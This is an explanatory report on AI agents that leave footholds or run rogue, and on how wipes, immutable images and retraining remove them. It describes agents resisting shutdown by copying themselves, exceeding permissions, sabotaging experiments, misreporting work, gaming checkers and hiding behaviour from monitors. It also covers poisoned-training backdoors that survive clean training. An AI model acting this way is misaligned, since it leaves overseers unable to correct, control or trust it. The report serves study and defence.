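METR's Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR used this to judge whether the companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, and how much effort it would take to stop one.

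METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to assess the agents' capabilities. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

METR assessed agents' motives using documented incidents, the incentives in the companies' training, and the companies' own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations or to tests designed to measure a tendency to misbehave. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

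METR assessed opportunity by examining the companies' safeguards. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside found weaknesses but concluded that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary on the findings, explains that an agent that inherits an employee's permissions could use roughly that employee's computing power to run more agents. To stay in place for weeks, however, it would have to get a long series of steps right while investigators compared many separate records. At Anthropic and OpenAI, access to a model's weights also needs approval from two people, which makes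 it harder for an agent to copy the model elsewhere.

The companies had no right to approve the published report, but each could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. They could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of these choices.

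### The incident catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the cases collected for the report, 44 so far. In each, an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores the cases for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and 25 involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

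The catalogue has no score for persistence, so its totals can't be used to tell how many agents left a foothold. Concealment can work against persistence, because hiding something may mean deleting it. 80,000 Hours describes a case reported by Anthropic in which an agent gave up on a difficult puzzle, tricked the program that checked its answer, and arranged for the trick to delete itself afterwards.

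The figures don't give a rate either, because METR selected the cases. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and behaviour. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

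### How the summer's events changed the picture

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Events in June and July weakened some of its conclusions about the agents from February and March, but not others.

The catalogue's reassurance about logs is weaker now that Wijk and colleagues have found false output in some of the July agents' session records. Agents also worked together better than METR's remarks about their poor strategy might have suggested. Hundreds of them divided up the work on Hugging Face, which let them do things that the reviewers doubted a single agent of similar ability could have done.

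The conclusion about a determined shutdown has held up better. Agents returned after OpenAI's first rebuild, but the company was not yet trying to shut them down, and no public report describes a return after the second clean-up. Whether the incident was a rogue deployment is also debatable, since OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, but did not know what many of them were doing.

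### The wiki incident

In May and June 2026, other OpenAI agents kept a message board on public wikis, which anyone can edit. The agents were doing web research and already had permission to read the internet, so unlike the ExploitGym agents, they did not have to break out of a closed environment. Four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered the board and published their findings in September.

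According to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May, and on 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. A moderator removed the posts on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the ten years before the agents' posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

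On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in a predictable order. They made backup copies that the moderator would reach last, and one agent posted a notice telling readers where to look if the original page disappeared.

Each backup page was a foothold made only of information. It took effect when another agent visited it, and it could survive the deletion of the original page but not a thorough clean-up of the wiki. It also left an obvious trace in the wiki's edit history, which the researchers later used to reconstruct the deleted pages. The agents made these copies in response to a clean-up already under way, and no report suggests that anyone had told them to.

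Their messages suggest a practical reason, as the tasks seem to have had a time limit and agents were leaving one another answers. But *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also shared advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. So at least some of them probably knew that OpenAI would object, which would make them misaligned by the definition used here.

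The activity stopped on 22 June. Visitors with links to OpenAI had been to the site, and the researchers inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. A short burst of edits on a different subject followed on 1 and 2 July. Nobody has shown whether those agents used anything the earlier ones had left behind.

It is also unclear how the agents found such an obscure site. Willison suggests they may have learned about it in training. If agents that used the wiki scored well, training could have made later versions of the model more likely to go there, and deleting every page would not remove that tendency. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation when Willison wrote.

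A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found activity by these agents on 12 more websites, some of it outside the period the researchers had first described.

### Notes and files in later disclosures

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. The company then set up a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour. In four of the system's first six cases, published on 17 September, agents left notes or files that could influence later work.

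*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes two incidents in which models wrote notes to themselves during training. In the first, an unreleased version of Astra instructed itself in notes to disregard its usual constraints. One note included the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments". OpenAI found 27 such cases in the training run, which one of its researchers called relatively infrequent. In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes "many" times to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour, including an instruction to be transparent only if asked.

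In the other two cases, agents shared material with one another. In one, agents used Artifactory as a message board. In the other, agents had instructions to use only local files, but they could not reach one another's files, so they uploaded their files to public websites.

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. An agent that breaks a rule does not necessarily try to keep its access afterwards, and many of these cases show overreach without obvious persistence. For example, one agent got past the access controls of a government website to download 24 years of hospital data, and another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

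The behaviour has also appeared outside OpenAI's models. The law firm Steptoe describes cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public GitHub repository into a shared message board. Later agents used the instructions and files that earlier ones had left.

### Simulations that put the agent under pressure

In real incidents, outsiders often cannot tell what an agent knew or what else it might have done. Researchers can control both in a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Anthropic, 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used an automated auditor called Petri to simulate the people and computer systems around an agent. They tested models from six companies in invented workplaces, generally with 20 runs per model, and used a separate model to classify the results.

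In one sabotage scenario, the agent worked at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that would alter another model, but its manager had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it planted a file that made the experiment change nothing, then reported success. The file resembled a persistence mechanism because it took effect later, when the scheduled experiment started, but it spoiled one experiment rather than preserving the agent's access.

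In one run, Kimi K2.6 made an unauthorised backup of a saved version of the model and hid what it had done. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although many of them openly paused or changed the experiment without permission.

The clearest persistence-like behaviour is in a case outside the main results. Gemini was running in OpenClaw, a harness that gives an agent broad permissions, with instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown. When the operator told it to finish up, its first response was, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public repository and asked readers to make their own copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request but secretly saved another copy.

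The files held the agent's notes, not the model itself, so they could have had an effect only if someone later loaded them into an agent. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often this behaviour occurred. Their main measurements covered sabotage, fraud, false labelling and leaks of confidential information, but not persistence.

They also looked for scenarios in which models would fail and adjusted those scenarios against particular models, so the rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The model hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion does not clearly explain the result.

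### What 20,574 coding sessions could reveal

Records of everyday work avoid the problem of invented scenarios. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Developers had published the records or agreed to their publication. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, counting only those in which the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. They found 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

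Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misreported their own work in 23% and went beyond the request in 10%. An episode could belong to more than one category. In most episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. In about 8.5%, the agent damaged something, usually the code it was working on. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 cases, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

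The study uses "misalignment" much more broadly than this report does, to include honest mistakes and misunderstandings. It also describes misalignment as persisting between sessions, but this means only that problems recurred, which could happen without an agent leaving a foothold. Of sessions that followed one with an episode in the same repository, 52% contained an episode themselves, compared with 34% otherwise.

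The study did not measure persistence in the security sense. About 29 of the damaging episodes affected the environment or its configuration, but the published categories do not separate a lasting means of access from a broken setting. The method also relies on developers' complaints, so it would miss the most important cases, such as a scheduled job that an agent leaves behind and the developer never notices. Serious damage was rare in these sessions, which is reassuring about visible failures but is not evidence that hidden persistence is rare.

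The developers who shared their sessions may not be typical, and the kind of work matters too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that were often given very difficult work that is not easy to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes misbehaviour more common and more visible.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that training rewards models for finishing a task, or appearing to finish it. A foothold may then be useful because it saves work or provides something the task needs. OpenAI found support for this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the automatic scorer rewarded the result. Another had to set the time on a social media post but had no way to do so on the site,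 so it took full control of its machine to change the time. Training rewarded that as well. Such probing of the environment became more common during one of the training runs.

This explanation also fits the conditions under which agents misbehave. In the July tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was hard and they had been working on it for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly observes that a model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to take unwanted actions. A limited computing budget can also give an agent a reason to look for resources elsewhere. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular AI model, but the account had no credit left, so Claude switched to a free service it had found online.

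The explanation works less well for notes that tell a model to stop being subservient. These notes might help with a task indirectly, by making the model less likely to stop when it meets a rule, but that is speculation.

The notes may also be ordinary working memory. When a session grows too long for a model to process at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. An agent that writes to its "future self" may only be preparing for this. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, an essay about a case reported by Reuters, points out that notes for the same agent later in its task, or for helpers on that task, would be normal apart from their content. Notes meant to help other agents escape control would be much more worrying. Even if agents write notes as working memory, that does not explain why a note would recommend hiding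 a mistake.

Agents also copy one another. OpenAI names messages from other agents as one of the causes of the July incident, along with impossible tasks and long running times. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack on Hugging Face, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents thought joining would help the shared project, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. However, the agent that started the main board had no example to copy.

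The last possibility is that an agent treats continued operation as a goal in itself. Gemini's reaction to the simulated shutdown is the most direct evidence for this, because copying its memory did not help with its assigned task. But the model may have been playing the part of a threatened AI, as the scenario suggested. The July agents that ended their own runs to help others are evidence against a general drive to keep running. METR also reported that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, which is further evidence against such a drive, although METR published this before most of the summer's incidents came to light.

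These explanations can all be partly right. On the wiki, for example, an agent could have saved a page to finish its own task, and others could have copied the method because they saw it work.

### Evidence that would separate them

The explanations lead to different predictions about how an agent will act when its circumstances change. The table lists these predictions, which are inferences rather than results.

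| Change in the test | If task reward is the cause | If it is working memory | If it is imitation | If the agent wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes easy | Few footholds | Fewer notes, because sessions are shorter | Little change while others set an example | Little change |
| The agent sees no trace of other agents | Footholds continue on hard tasks | Notes continue | Footholds mostly disappear | Footholds continue |
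| The task is over and the score is final | No reason to leave anything new | Notes stop | Depends on what other agents did | Footholds continue |
| The operator asks for the foothold's removal | The agent removes it unless the task still needs it | The agent removes it | Depends on what other agents did | The agent resists or makes another copy |

Lynch and colleagues studied a different question, but their method would suit this one. They asked models to label records in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts. When the stated consequence was reversed, the figure fell to 17%. The records were the same in both cases, so the difference shows that the stated consequence affected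 the model's answer.

That result is itself relevant to persistence, because the model was trying to influence its successors through their training data. Researchers could use the same approach to test footholds directly, by keeping the task fixed and changing only whether a foothold would improve the score or let the agent continue running. None of the studies described here did this.

An agent's written reasoning would help researchers interpret the results, but it may not reliably show the agent's motives. Nolan reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Researchers will therefore need to rely more on what agents do. They could record the state of the machine, the repository and the connected accounts before and after each session of ordinary coding work, and count everything the agent left behind, whether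 or not the developer noticed it.

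## What reimaging removes and what it leaves

Reimaging a machine, which means wiping and reinstalling it, removes even footholds that nobody has found. This is useful when an agent may have changed more than anyone noticed. But reimaging only affects that machine, and many of the footholds described so far were elsewhere. It also doesn't change the AI model, so the agent may do the same thing in its next session.

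### Containment, eradication and recovery

Incident-response guidance places the wipe late in a longer process. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide for organisations, describes the stages. Containment stops an incident from spreading, for example by halting an infected container. Eradication removes footholds and entry points, which includes deleting malware, disabling accounts the intruder used and repairing the flaws that let the intruder in. Recovery returns systems to normal work, often by rebuilding them or restoring them from clean backups.

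Before wiping anything, responders try to find out how far the intrusion reaches. Nelson and colleagues advise them to look for signs of persistence on other likely targets as well as on the machines they already suspect. They warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely somewhere nobody is watching. CISA's 2021 incident-response playbook for US federal agencies similarly tells responders to account for every means of persistent access before they start eradication.

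The wipe can make that search harder by destroying evidence. A scheduled job left on a disk may show which server it contacts or which key it uses, and either could lead responders to another foothold. Responders therefore copy disks and logs before wiping, as OpenAI did in July when it kept the storage of the server it took offline. The same evidence may also show whether a coding agent was misaligned, hijacked or mistaken. Rebuilding a container every night destroys this evidence unless operators store session records and copies of the disk elsewhere.

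Investigating first is risky because the intruder keeps access in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues warn that when an organisation deliberately lets an attacker continue in order to watch, the attacker could use the time to gain more privileges or reach other systems. Operators of a coding agent have an easier choice, because they can stop its sessions at once and investigate afterwards, and a stopped agent can't react to what they do. But stopping the agent doesn't stop a scheduled job, cancel a copied token or prevent other agents from reading a note it left.

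Removing a capable intruder from a large network can be slow. After Russian intelligence officers broke into US agencies and companies through SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, CISA published guidance on evicting them. Goldstein (2021) acknowledged in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that some organisations would find the full procedure time-consuming or need outside help. According to Cybersecurity Help's *CISA releases Eviction Guidance for SolarWinds, Microsoft O365 compromises* (2021), the procedure covers an organisation's own network and its cloud services, and includes a check that the eviction worked.

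MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes CISA's Jermaine Roebuck as saying that organisations had struggled for years with "the correct sequencing of actions" when evicting advanced intruders. CISA has released a tool to help, which MITRE built under contract. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (CISA, 2025) describes a database of countermeasures and a web application that assembles them into a plan. According to CISA, the tool matches responders' findings with suitable countermeasures. The plan can therefore only be as complete as the findings they enter.

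### What a wipe clears

The table shows what happens to a foothold when operators wipe the machine or container where the agent worked. The entries are inferences from how these systems usually work.

| Where the foothold is | After the wipe | What else the clean-up needs |
|---|---|---|
| System files, local jobs and services | Gone, provided the stored image is clean | Nothing more on that machine |
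| Local user accounts | Gone | A search for matching accounts on other machines |
| Home directory on the machine's own disk | Gone, unless somebody restores it | A check of anything copied back |
| Mounted volume | Unchanged | Separate cleaning or replacement |
| Backup | Unchanged, and able to bring the foothold back | A copy from before the first suspicious session |
| Remote repository or package store | Unchanged; the new machine downloads from it again | Correction of every affected branch and stored copy |
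| Issued token or key | Only the local copy is gone | Revocation by the service that accepts it |
| Account on an outside service | Unchanged | Removal on that service |

A laptop's home directory is normally on the same disk as the operating system, so reimaging the laptop removes a changed shell profile or an added SSH key. In a container, those changes survive a rebuild if the home directory is mounted from outside.

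Restoring files after reimaging a laptop can, however, bring the foothold back. A backup made after the foothold appeared contains it, and an online service that synchronises settings between machines may too. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and checking the restored system again before anyone uses it. If the foothold went unnoticed for two months, the newest backup that is certainly clean is two months old. Recovery is easier for developers than for most people because their code is normally in a remote repository. They can restore documents, download the code again after somebody has reviewed it, and set up their shell and editor from scratch.

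Nelson and colleagues add that responders may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is highly sophisticated and they do not fully understand its methods. An intruder with enough control can sometimes alter the software built into a machine's components, and wiping the disk does not undo those changes. A coding agent confined to a container would first have to break out of it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

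### A container, a home volume and a token

Suppose an agent works in a container that operators rebuild every 24 hours. Its home directory is on a volume that they replace every 180 days, and its access token is valid for 90 days. These figures are invented, but none would be unusual.

If the agent adds a scheduled job to the container, the job lasts until the next rebuild, at most 24 hours later. If the agent is equally likely to add it at any time of day, the job lasts 12 hours on average. The same reasoning gives the averages for the other two footholds.

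| Foothold | Longest life | Average life | Effect of the daily rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the container | 24 hours | 12 hours | Ends it |
| Copied token | 90 days | 45 days | None |
| Change in the home volume | 180 days | 90 days | None |

How long the job lasts on average also depends on when people work. If the rebuild happens at midnight and agents run only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., a job lasts between 7 and 15 hours, or 11 on average. Moving the rebuild to 6 p.m. reduces the average to 5 hours without adding rebuilds.

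Suppose the agent leaves all three footholds on the first day of a new volume and a new token. The job disappears within a day and the token expires on day 90, but the change in the home volume remains until day 180. Some form of persistence therefore lasts as long as the longest-lived foothold, which is 180 days. Rebuilding the container every hour would not shorten this. Replacing the volume every 30 days would reduce it to 90 days, and only a shorter-lived token would then reduce it further.

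The calculation assumes that no foothold can renew another. If the change in the home volume restarts the job whenever a new container uses it, the job returns after every rebuild. If the token lets its holder create new tokens, its expiry date no longer limits access.

A staggered clean-up can also fail when footholds can restore each other. For example, a team might replace the container on Monday and clean the home volume on Tuesday. On Monday evening, the change in the volume puts the job back. On Tuesday, soon after the team cleans the volume, the job restores the change, so both footholds are in place again.

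To avoid this, the team would stop the container, disconnect the volume and revoke the token before starting anything new. Removing footholds all at once matters less when they are independent, but responders rarely know at the start whether they are. Both problems occurred in the earlier incidents. In July, one agent restored an altered container image that had disappeared from the cache. At Grafana Labs, an intruder returned three days later using a single credential that the company had failed to replace.

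Sometimes a fixed order is necessary as well, as with the npm worm that deleted a victim's files if a stolen token stopped working.

### When vendors and agencies doubted the reset

Two recent cases involved appliances, which are devices sold with the vendor's software preinstalled. Neither involved an AI agent, but both raised the question of whether a patch or a reset was enough.

In May 2023, Barracuda discovered that intruders had been breaking into its email-filtering appliances through a previously unknown flaw since at least October 2022. The company issued a patch within days, but on 6 June it told customers with affected appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the attacks, reported that the intruders had reacted to the first repairs by changing their malware and adding more ways to persist.

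Mandiant later found that the intruders had also prepared for customers replacing their appliances. They had put malicious code into the settings that some appliances saved as a backup, so loading that backup onto a new appliance could infect it.

In early 2024, intruders were exploiting flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance that lets employees reach their company's network from outside. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect these appliances by 2 February. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to reset and rebuild it and replace any passwords, keys and certificates it might have exposed.

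On 29 February, CISA and several partner agencies warned that even a factory reset might not remove an intruder. CISA had found in a laboratory that an intruder could keep full control of an appliance after a reset. Ivanti replied that neither it nor its security partners knew of any intruder who had persisted on a customer's appliance after the recommended updates and reset. It also argued that an intruder who tried CISA's method remotely would lose the connection. Mandiant had found malware designed to survive a reset, but the attempts it saw had failed because the malware did not account for a change of encryption key.

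CISA and Ivanti could both be right about the facts, since a method can work in a laboratory before anyone uses it successfully in an attack. They mainly disagreed about how cautious customers should be. CISA's caution seems reasonable for a device that protects a whole network and can't easily be inspected by its owner.

Most development containers can be reset more reliably than these appliances. A factory reset relies on software stored on the device, which an intruder with full control may be able to alter. The host computer replaces a container from outside, and an agent inside normally cannot alter that process. Cloud virtual machines have a similar advantage. But if the agent takes control of the host, operators have to rebuild the host too.

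### The same model returns

After a successful wipe, operators usually restart the agent with the same model, and often with the same task, repository and permissions. If it left a foothold because the task was difficult and the foothold helped, it has the same reason to leave another.

Suppose an agent leaves an unwanted foothold in one of every 1,000 sessions, and a team runs 200 sessions a day. The team would get a new foothold every five days on average. The average number present at any moment is the number of new footholds per day multiplied by their average life in days. If every foothold is in a container that operators rebuild daily, each lasts half a day on average, so the average number present is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and on most days there are none. If they are all copied tokens that remain valid for 45 days on average, the number is 0.2 × 45, or 9.

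Frequent rebuilding therefore helps even when the agent keeps creating footholds, provided that they are in the container. It reduces how long each foothold lasts but not how often new ones appear, and the real rate at which they appear is unknown.

If a model behaves a certain way after a wipe because of a tendency it learned in training, that is closer to re-entry than to survival. The tendency is not a foothold as defined here, since no agent left it in the development environment. The new message board that agents invented after OpenAI's first rebuild may be an example, since those agents had trained while the old board existed.

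Operators can make the behaviour less likely by changing the agent's instructions, tasks or permissions. Removing the tendency itself would require more training or a different model. The best measurements of how well training removes unwanted behaviour come from experiments where researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

### How long planted behaviour lasts

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears when the model's input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally, and its weights look like any other large file of numbers.

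According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic had earlier shown that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour. That work concerned models that wrote text, including code. Research published in October and November 2026 tested models that act as agents and run commands.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how poisoned training data and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run harmful code. Three of the researchers also worked on a more detailed experimental study with Northeastern University, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). It considers an attacker who fine-tunes an openly available model on data that includes poisoned examples, then publishes the result for others to download.

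One of the actions they planted was a lasting change to the user's shell profile. When the trigger appeared in an unfamiliar repository, a model with 4 billion weights (4B) made this change in 94.8% of attempts, and a 9B model in 84.1%. Reimaging the machine would remove the altered profile, but if the developer reinstalled the same model and it encountered the trigger again, it would probably make the same change.

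The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The backdoor still worked in 96.2% of attempts for the 4B model and 83.8% for the 9B model. The 4B model also scored slightly higher than the clean original on one coding benchmark and slightly lower on another, so nobody would have detected the backdoor from its ordinary performance.

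Switching to a new harness did not reliably stop the backdoor either. In a separate comparison with the 4B model, the backdoor worked in 97% of attempts in Claude Code, the harness its training examples were prepared for. Without any adaptation, it also worked in 74% of attempts in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. In these cases, replacing all the software around the model would have made the attack less reliable but would not have stopped it.

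However, the backdoor required heavy poisoning. The main results came from training on one poisoned example for every two clean ones. At one for every ten or fewer, the backdoor never worked in unfamiliar repositories. An attacker who trains and publishes a model can easily include enough poisoned examples, but someone who only slips a few into another developer's training data probably cannot.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could succeed with far less by poisoning an earlier stage of training. They trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. (A token here is a short piece of text, not a credential.) They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request.

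After all the clean training, the 4B agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for only 10.5%. The rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B.

Clean training weakens some backdoors considerably. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, began with models in which a backdoor worked every time, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on examples of successful software repairs. The backdoor's success rate fell to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks then left these rates almost unchanged.

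In the same study, an attacker could prepare a backdoor to last longer. The prepared version still worked in 74% of attempts on the 7B model after fine-tuning and in 76% after reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, poisoned fine-tuning | 4B | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, poisoned fine-tuning | 9B | 84.1% | 83.8% |
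| Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning, best of 32 tries | 4B | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning | 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning | 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning | 30B | 7% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, prepared to last | 7B | 74% | 76% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because Zhan and colleagues gave the model one try at each of 100 test cases, whereas Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries succeeded. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is consistent with an average success rate of about 8% per try, though the average could be higher. The backdoor that survived from pretraining may therefore be no more reliable in a single session than the ones that fine-tuning weakened. But even a backdoor that rarely works has many chances to succeed if the agent runs thousands of sessions.

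In every row, reinforcement learning made little difference. A plausible reason is that it rewards the model for completing ordinary tasks in which the trigger never appears, so the training never penalizes the hidden response.

### What this means for a misaligned agent

The experiments show that training on clean data does not reliably remove planted behaviour. They are weaker evidence about tendencies a model acquires by itself. A backdoor links a trigger to a fixed action, but an agent that leaves footholds when a task is hard has to recognise many situations and choose a suitable action in each. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour more complex than a memorised string would last as well.

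A general tendency may appear during ordinary training, which gives developers more chances to notice and penalise it. But if leaving something behind helps the model finish its tasks, further training on those tasks could strengthen the tendency. The experiments don't settle which effect would be stronger, because the planted actions did not help the model earn a reward.

The models were also small, with at most 30 billion weights, and far less capable than the leading agents of late 2026. But small models are used in practice, partly because developers can run them on their own computers. Companies also build on larger open models made by other companies. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody has reported a backdoor in either model, but a company in Cursor's position inherits whatever the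 original model learned.

Reinstalling a model from the same file doesn't change its behaviour, so the closest equivalent to reimaging is going back to an earlier version. This works if the developer knows at what stage the unwanted behaviour entered and kept a copy from before it. If the cause is in the pretraining data, every later version inherits it, and the developer would have to start again from clean data or use an unrelated model. Customers of a hosted model can't roll it back or retrain it themselves, but they can ask the provider to act or switch to another provider.

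Checking the model for backdoors before reinstalling it would help, and researchers have made some progress on this. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that a scanner identified 36 of 41 models in which researchers had planted a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires changes to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, and reports that leading AI agents can detect such changes.

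Methods like these look for something an attacker added. A tendency that developed over a whole training run may have no single trigger to reconstruct and no small group of altered neurons to find. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run, because even a hidden behaviour has to produce a command before it can do harm. The same check would apply to an agent that nobody had poisoned, and it could block an attempt at persistence before there was anything to wipe.

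## Immutable images and the parts that stay writable

With an immutable image, operators replace the whole system routinely, not just when they suspect a problem, and nobody edits it between replacements. This removes most of the places in the operating system where an agent could leave a foothold. But an agent has to change files to write software, so parts of its environment must stay writable. The image also comes from a source that somebody, possibly the agent, can change.

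### How a team makes and runs an image

The process starts with a recipe, a text file that names a base system, the packages to install and the settings to apply. Developers keep it in a repository like other code. A build service builds the image from the recipe and calculates its content hash, a short string computed from all the image's data. Changing any part of the image changes the hash. The service or a member of the team then signs the hash with a private key, so that other machines can check who approved the image.

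A machine downloads the image, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and boots from it. To update a package, a developer edits the recipe and the service builds a new image. Machines switch to the new image and discard the old system, so nobody has to log in and repair a running machine.

Some running systems restrict changes more strictly than others. A strict system blocks all writes outside a few listed folders, so an agent can't add a system-wide service, create a local account or edit the system's shell profile. In an ordinary container, programs can write almost anywhere, but the changes go into a temporary layer on top of the image. Deleting the container discards that layer, but restarting it usually doesn't, so an altered system file would still be there after a restart.

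Coding agents mostly need the looser form because they install tools as they work. Their changes to the operating system then last as long as the container.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program in a container take over the host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel still needs another flaw to reach the host. Virtual machines traditionally start more slowly and use more memory than containers, but micro-VMs reduce both startup time and memory use by leaving out most of the simulated hardware.

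This difference mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents used a Linux flaw to take control of the machine running their container. If they had been in a virtual machine, the same flaw would probably have given them control of only the virtual machine.

Terok, Vyskočil and colleagues' sandbox system, uses containers by default and offers micro-VMs as an experimental option. It is designed for an untrusted agent on a trusted host with trusted isolation software, so it isn't meant to prevent escapes from a container or micro-VM.

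Stronger isolation does not help with files that the agent legitimately shares with the host. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that programs outside a sandbox may read what the agent wrote inside it.

### What has to stay writable

Four parts of the environment usually have to accept changes. The entries below are inferences from how these parts normally work.

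| Writable part | Why the work needs it | What could persist there | How operators can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The agent edits code there | Hooks, editor tasks, instruction files, build settings | Delete it after each task and keep only reviewed commits |
| Caches | Downloading and compiling everything again is slow | Altered packages or build results that later sessions load | Give each task its own cache, or let agents only read a shared one |
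| Credentials | The agent has to reach its model, the repository and package stores | A copied key that works from elsewhere | Keep the keys outside and add them to outgoing requests |
| Agent memory | Later sessions use notes from earlier ones | Instructions that steer later sessions | Start each session from a copy that a person has reviewed |

Memory is the hardest of these to restrict. Operators can often let an agent use a credential without giving it the key, and they can delete a cache without losing any work. But memory is meant to influence later sessions, so blocking all such influence also removes the benefit. Reviewing the notes preserves some of that benefit if the reviewer can tell useful notes from harmful ones.

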